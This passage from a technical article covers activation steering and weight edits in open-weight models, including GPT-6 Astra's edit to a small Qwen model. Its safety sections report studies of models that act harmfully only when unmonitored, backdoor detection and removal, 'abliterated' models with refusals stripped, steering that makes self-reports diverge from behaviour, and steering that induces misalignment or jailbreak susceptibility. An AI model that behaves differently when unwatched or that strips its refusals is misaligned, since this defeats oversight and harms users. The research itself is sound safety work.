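One argument for using a vector instead of a prompt is that its strength is adjustable. This helps little with answer length, because a prompt can ask for 70 words, while a scale of −1 will give different lengths for different questions. It helps more in fiction, where users of jukofyork's vectors can try nihilism at 0.3 and then at 0.5, a difference that is hard to describe in a prompt. Vogel's honesty scales suggest, though, that equal increases in scale may not change the text by equal amounts.

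A vector also uses no context. This saves only a few tokens for "be brief", but a later experiment with weight edits suggests that the saving can extend to small tasks. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had frontier models edit the weights of weaker models so that the weaker models could do a task without examples in the prompt. In most runs, the editing model measured how the examples shifted the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, then wrote that shift into the weights. Across six tasks, the edited models were as accurate as models given example prompts or fine-tuning, but they did worse when the wording of the prompt changed. When the editing models had only the given examples to work from, only the strongest editor still matched that accuracy. These results fall short of fitting a codebase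 into a vector, but they go further than Goedecke's scepticism might suggest.

The strongest reply is that training gives a model some behavior that a user can't change by prompting. After publishing, Goedecke added that several readers, including antirez, had named refusals as the main example. antirez also argued that permanent changes to the weights can damage a model's abilities more than steering, which a user can switch on only when needed. A large part of the appeal for antirez was that DwarfStar 4 was the first local setup in which steering let the model "be used with more freedom".

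### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model

Goedecke expected any practical uses to show up within six months. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that they had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Instruction-following scores tripled.

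The small model's main problem was getting stuck repeating itself. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens before the edit, and 33.1% did afterward. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains Astra's method. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, with one text in each pair showing productive reasoning and the other showing reasoning that went in circles. It ran them through the model, averaged the hidden states for each kind and took the difference. A control vector is made the same way, except that Astra used examples of the behavior in place of instructions.

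Astra then built the correction into the weights. The output y of a layer's feed-forward part is a weighted sum of fixed columns of numbers:

y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

The columns w are part of the model's weights, and the activations a depend on the text. Astra replaced a column w with w − s(d·w)d, where d is the direction for looping. Applying this change to every column turns the output y into y − s d (d·y), which is DwarfStar 4's formula.

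To see why, let w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (1, 3), with both activations equal to 1, so that y = (3, 4) as before. With d = (1, 0) and s = 1, the columns become (0, 1) and (0, 3), and the output is (0, 4).

Astra tried several versions on the same two layers, each on a fresh batch of mathematics problems.

| Edit | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, s = 1 | 33% |
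| All columns, s = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, s = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, s = 6 | 55% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the gain depends on the particular direction Astra found. Because each batch was different, the smaller gaps may be partly due to chance.

Astra kept the last version, which changes only the columns that pushed hardest toward looping when the text was looping. In the toy case, editing w₁ alone at s = 6 turns it into (−10, 1). When both columns are active, the output is (−9, 4), which points strongly away from looping. When a₁ is zero, the output is (1, 3), the same as before the edit. The correction is therefore strong only when the loop-writing columns are active.

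Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as evidence that language models can work directly on neural network weights. A day later, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra had written Python programs and run the small model in this experiment, whereas in other experiments it had only read raw weights. Two weeks later, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is a special case of activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved on it by training a second vector that sets the steering strength.

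A fixed control vector can't do this, and that weakness made Zou and colleagues lukewarm about the simple method. llama.cpp can still run the edited model because the correction is stored in the weights. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* replays recordings of the edited model running in llama.cpp at 4-bit precision.

Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's own output. Barry saw a smaller difference. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for columns and strengths with a standard optimization problem, which finds the smallest edit that pushes looping tokens away from the loop direction by at least a set amount and barely affects productive tokens. Each solution took about a minute. The new edit changed 8 columns per layer with Astra's direction and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's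 own edit in the same test. It scored 47.8% with a direction from the model's own output.

Looping is a better case for steering than answer length because it is a fault of the model, and an instruction to stop would probably do little, though confirming that would require a direct comparison with such a prompt. The jump in accuracy doesn't contradict Goedecke's doubts about a vector for intelligence, because the small model could already solve many of the problems if it stopped looping. Astra couldn't meaningfully improve mathematics on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

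Training can fix the same fault, as Goedecke would expect. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) uses gradient descent, the usual training method, to find a tiny edit that stops the loops and complements Astra's. The core of the trained edit is four columns of weights that amount to a constant steering vector, the same kind of push that llama.cpp applies with a control vector.

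## Safety experiments on open-weight models

When GPT-6 Astra edited the small Qwen model, it also tried a random direction, which barely changed the results. Safety researchers use the same comparison to test whether a direction inside a model causes a behavior. They can often build a probe, a simple classifier that detects a trait such as deception from the activations. A working probe shows that the activations contain information about the trait, but that information may never affect the model's behavior. If adding the probe's direction changes the behavior and adding random directions of the same size doesn't, the probe's direction very likely helps produce the behavior.

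*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports a causal test of this kind on models that had learned to choose harmful options only when a scenario said that nobody was monitoring them. A vector computed from a single prompt without that statement led them to choose harmful options in monitored scenarios too.

These experiments use open-weight models, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them. Researchers mostly write their own code instead of using llama.cpp. Their results can still apply to llama.cpp if their code also adds αv to the hidden state at every token, although a quantized model may respond somewhat differently.

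### Switching off a backdoor

More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered them to stop refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Because the altered weights already differ from the original's, a user can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

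In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had published in a post on catching backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

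A direction can be good for detecting a trigger but useless for controlling the behavior it causes. Suppose a trigger moves the hidden state from (0, 0) to (3, 3), and the bad behavior depends only on the second number. A probe that reads the first number will detect the trigger every time. Subtracting 3 along the probe's direction gives (0, 3), which hides the trigger from the probe but doesn't change the bad behavior. Something like this may explain why the direction in *Ghost Hunt* failed to switch off the backdoor, but the failure alone doesn't show the cause.

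Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A multiple-choice question may need only one token, but a written answer needs hundreds, each building on text the model has already produced under steering. Im and Li's comparison of averages with PCA used two-option questions, so it is also weak evidence about written answers.

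*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) describes a benchmark for detection methods. Some of the methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed its backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the bad action and looked for its trigger. They trained steering vectors that produced the action, then interpreted the vectors to work out what would normally trigger it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

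The method in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) did better. It splits the activations of prompt pairs into components before choosing a direction, and it defended models against several state-of-the-art attacks. Steering may therefore become useful against backdoors, but an ordinary vector from contrastive prompts doesn't seem to be enough.

Researchers have had more success using steering to find out how fine-tuning changed a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They measured the difference in activations on the first few tokens of random text. When they added this difference to the model's activations during generation, the model produced text related to the fine-tuning data. Someone who knows which model a downloaded model was fine-tuned from could try the same comparison,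 though a backdoor that is inactive without its trigger may be much harder to detect this way.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered open-weight models without contrastive prompts. They used single columns of feed-forward weights, the kind that Astra edited, as steering vectors, and these worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. The corresponding neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

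### What a model reports and what it does

An auditor might also ask a model about itself. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) used steering to test how closely a model's answers about its appetite for risk correspond to the risks it takes.

Researchers steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. In one task, the model faced 32 cards and said in advance how many it would turn over. Most cards add points, but a loss card subtracts many points and ends the round. In the other task, the model said how many times it would pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the model loses all of it if the balloon bursts. The models also answered two questionnaires, one about general personality and one about risky activities such as gambling.

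The team made vectors in nine ways, which fall into the four groups below. For comparison, they also steered each model with eight random directions and measured how much the results varied. The table gives median effects in standard deviations of those random-direction results. The team counted a result as an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
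|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as to flip many cards | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions of a person changed the models' answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They didn't change the models' choices in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and task, and stronger steering didn't change that.

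The vectors made from the models' own choices seem far better at changing behavior, but they may not capture an appetite for risk. For one of them, Kocielnik and colleagues sorted card games by how many cards the model chose to turn over and took the difference between the high and low groups. A model presumably turns over more cards when a game looks favorable, so the vector may partly represent how favorable the game looks. The vectors kept only 7% of their effect on the task they weren't made from.

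Task instructions seemed to affect both choices and reports, but an instruction like "flip as many cards as possible" also pushes a model toward large numbers. After the researchers removed twelve directions for such shortcuts, including wording and quantities, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices, while the vectors from the models' own choices kept 74%.

The team then combined a vector that moved choices with one that moved reports. When both pointed toward risk or both toward caution, choices and reports moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the report vector, choices and reports moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases. A steered model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, and an auditor who relied on the questionnaire would draw the wrong conclusion.

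The team's code adds the vector at every token, across a band of middle layers, so the findings should also apply to llama.cpp. The code skips every other layer in the band, and a llama.cpp user can do the same by leaving those layers out of the control vector file. A vector made from prompts like "act as if you're a cautious person" will probably change how the model talks about caution more reliably than it changes the model's decisions. Similarly, Vogel's honesty vector made Mistral talk at length about honesty without admitting to the party. This limitation matters much more for an agent that spends money than for fiction, where the user only wants the text.

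The study covers one trait and single decisions, not long tasks. The researchers measured the probabilities of possible answers instead of having the models write them. In the balloon task, the bare numbers they counted accounted for only about 4% of the total probability, so the card results are more reliable.

### Steering that causes misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can cause it without changing the weights. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, measured the average change in activations, and added that change to the original models' activations.

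They then gave the models two sets of harmful requests, 313 in one and 300 in the other, and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent. The original Qwen3.5-27B gave none. Steering raised its rate to 23% on the first set and 35% on the second, slightly above the rates of the model fine-tuned on insecure code. Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 2% to 20% on the first set, while the fine-tuned version's rate was below 1%. In all six models, steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did.

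As a control, the researchers made a vector from a Qwen model fine-tuned on secure code. This vector produced no harmful answers, so the result depends on what the vector contains and not just on disturbing the model. However, the fine-tuned model itself gave harmful answers at rates of 10% and 15%, so the vector missed part of what fine-tuning had changed.

In a separate test of steering strength, the rate rose from 0.3% at the weakest setting to 37% at a moderate one, then fell to zero at the strongest. Only 4 of the model's 313 answers at the strongest setting were coherent enough to count, so the zero doesn't mean the model had become safe again.

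"Misalignment" is a rather broad word for these results. In the original work on fine-tuning, models could still refuse harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues mainly measured whether models complied with harmful requests, so their results are closer to a loss of refusals across many subjects. They do cite Dunefsky and Cohan, whose vectors for insecure code also led to harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

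The code for these experiments adds the vector in the same way as llama.cpp, but only to the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer. The general effect should carry over to llama.cpp, but the exact rates probably won't, because llama.cpp adds the vector at every token.

Xiong and colleagues, whose work Cao and colleagues review, found that vectors with harmless aims, such as making a model answer in a structured format, also made models easier to jailbreak, that is, to persuade to answer requests they would normally refuse. This finding is more relevant to home users, few of whom will make a vector from insecure code.

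Steering can weaken the refusals that a model learned in training. Removing the steering options from llama.cpp would do little to prevent this once a model's weights are public, since people can edit its activations with other software.

### How reliably a vector works

Vogel's single replies couldn't show how often a vector has the intended effect. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 test prompts for each. They averaged activation differences to make each vector and added it at a single layer, which a llama.cpp user can do by giving the same number for the first and last layer. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. Bas and Novak compared the results with those from prompts that told the same model whom to play.

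| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting for personality and misalignment, but much worse when the model had to draw on knowledge of a role or a person. This partly supports Goedecke's case for prompting. The score of 90.8 for personality measures how much of the trait appears in the text, and the risk-taking study suggests that the model's decisions may not match the trait it expresses.

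Answer quality was much worse than with prompting. Average relevance to the question fell from about 80 to 44.0, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include scales that a sensible user would avoid. As the scale rose, the trait first became stronger and then faded, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. A user who keeps raising the scale of a weak vector may therefore lose both the trait and the quality of the answers.

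Across the 50 behaviors, the size of the difference between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how well a vector worked. More examples seemed to help more than more sharply contrasting ones, since vectors for a vegan persona tolerated larger scales when Bas and Novak made them from more data.

Summaries are a useful test because a reader can check them against the source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. Their released code adds an average difference to the hidden state, which a user could also do with llama.cpp.

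Control vectors could change topic, sentiment and readability, but quality dropped substantially at scales above 2, though less in larger models. The models first invented facts that suited the vector, then began to repeat words associated with it. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability. They are more dangerous to users than repetition because a made-up detail is harder to notice in a cheerful summary that still reads well.

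Steering gave stronger control than prompting for the smallest Llama model. For larger models the two were about equal, and prompting had almost no effect on quality. Combining them gave the best results. With Gemma 3 12B, steering at a scale of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment as far as steering alone at about 1.5. A llama.cpp user can do the same by asking for the trait in the prompt and keeping the scale low.

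Even at a good scale, the same vector can work on one input and fail on the next, an observation that is the starting point of *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026). It is also uncertain what a successful vector contains. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) analyzed steering vectors for 950 concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The autoencoder's own features may partly explain this result, but the name on a vector file is still weak evidence of what the vector will do.

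### When scales and sums go wrong

Hewitt's results showed that a larger scale does not always give more of the same trait, and that two vectors together do not always give both traits. People who use control vectors tend to assume otherwise.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Inside the feed-forward parts of a model are functions that stay near zero until their input passes a threshold. Let r(x) be the simplest of these, which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that some behavior depends on the scale α through

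r(α − 1) − 2r(α − 2) + r(α − 3)

At a scale of 1 this is 0, at 2 it is 1, and at 3 it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The behavior appears at 2 and is gone by 3, where a different combination of thresholds could switch on something else.

Adding vectors together can go wrong in the same way. Let a and b be the pushes from two vectors, and suppose a third behavior depends on r(a + b − 1.5). A push of 1 from either vector alone gives 0, but a push of 1 from both gives 0.5, so the model shows a behavior that neither vector produced alone.

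Hewitt sees no reason to call averages of activations more natural than specially trained vectors, since both are odd objects. Vectors from gradient descent also tend to steer better with less loss of quality. Hewitt's reply is a fair answer to anyone who treats directions as the model's own concepts, but users still need to know how often ordinary vectors have unintended effects.

In the risk-taking study's mixtures, both effects went the intended way in about nine cases in ten when the vectors pointed toward the same attitude to risk, and in about three in four when they pointed toward opposite attitudes. Conditions were favorable because Kocielnik and colleagues chose vectors that strongly affected either choices or reports and had little effect on the other. They checked only the direction of each change, not its size.

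Adding ordinary vectors together often works, but not reliably enough to skip testing. A vector that works well at a scale of 0.5 may have a different effect at 1. A new combination is in effect a new vector, so users need to test it on several prompts at the scales they plan to use, and compare the full generated answers with unsteered ones.
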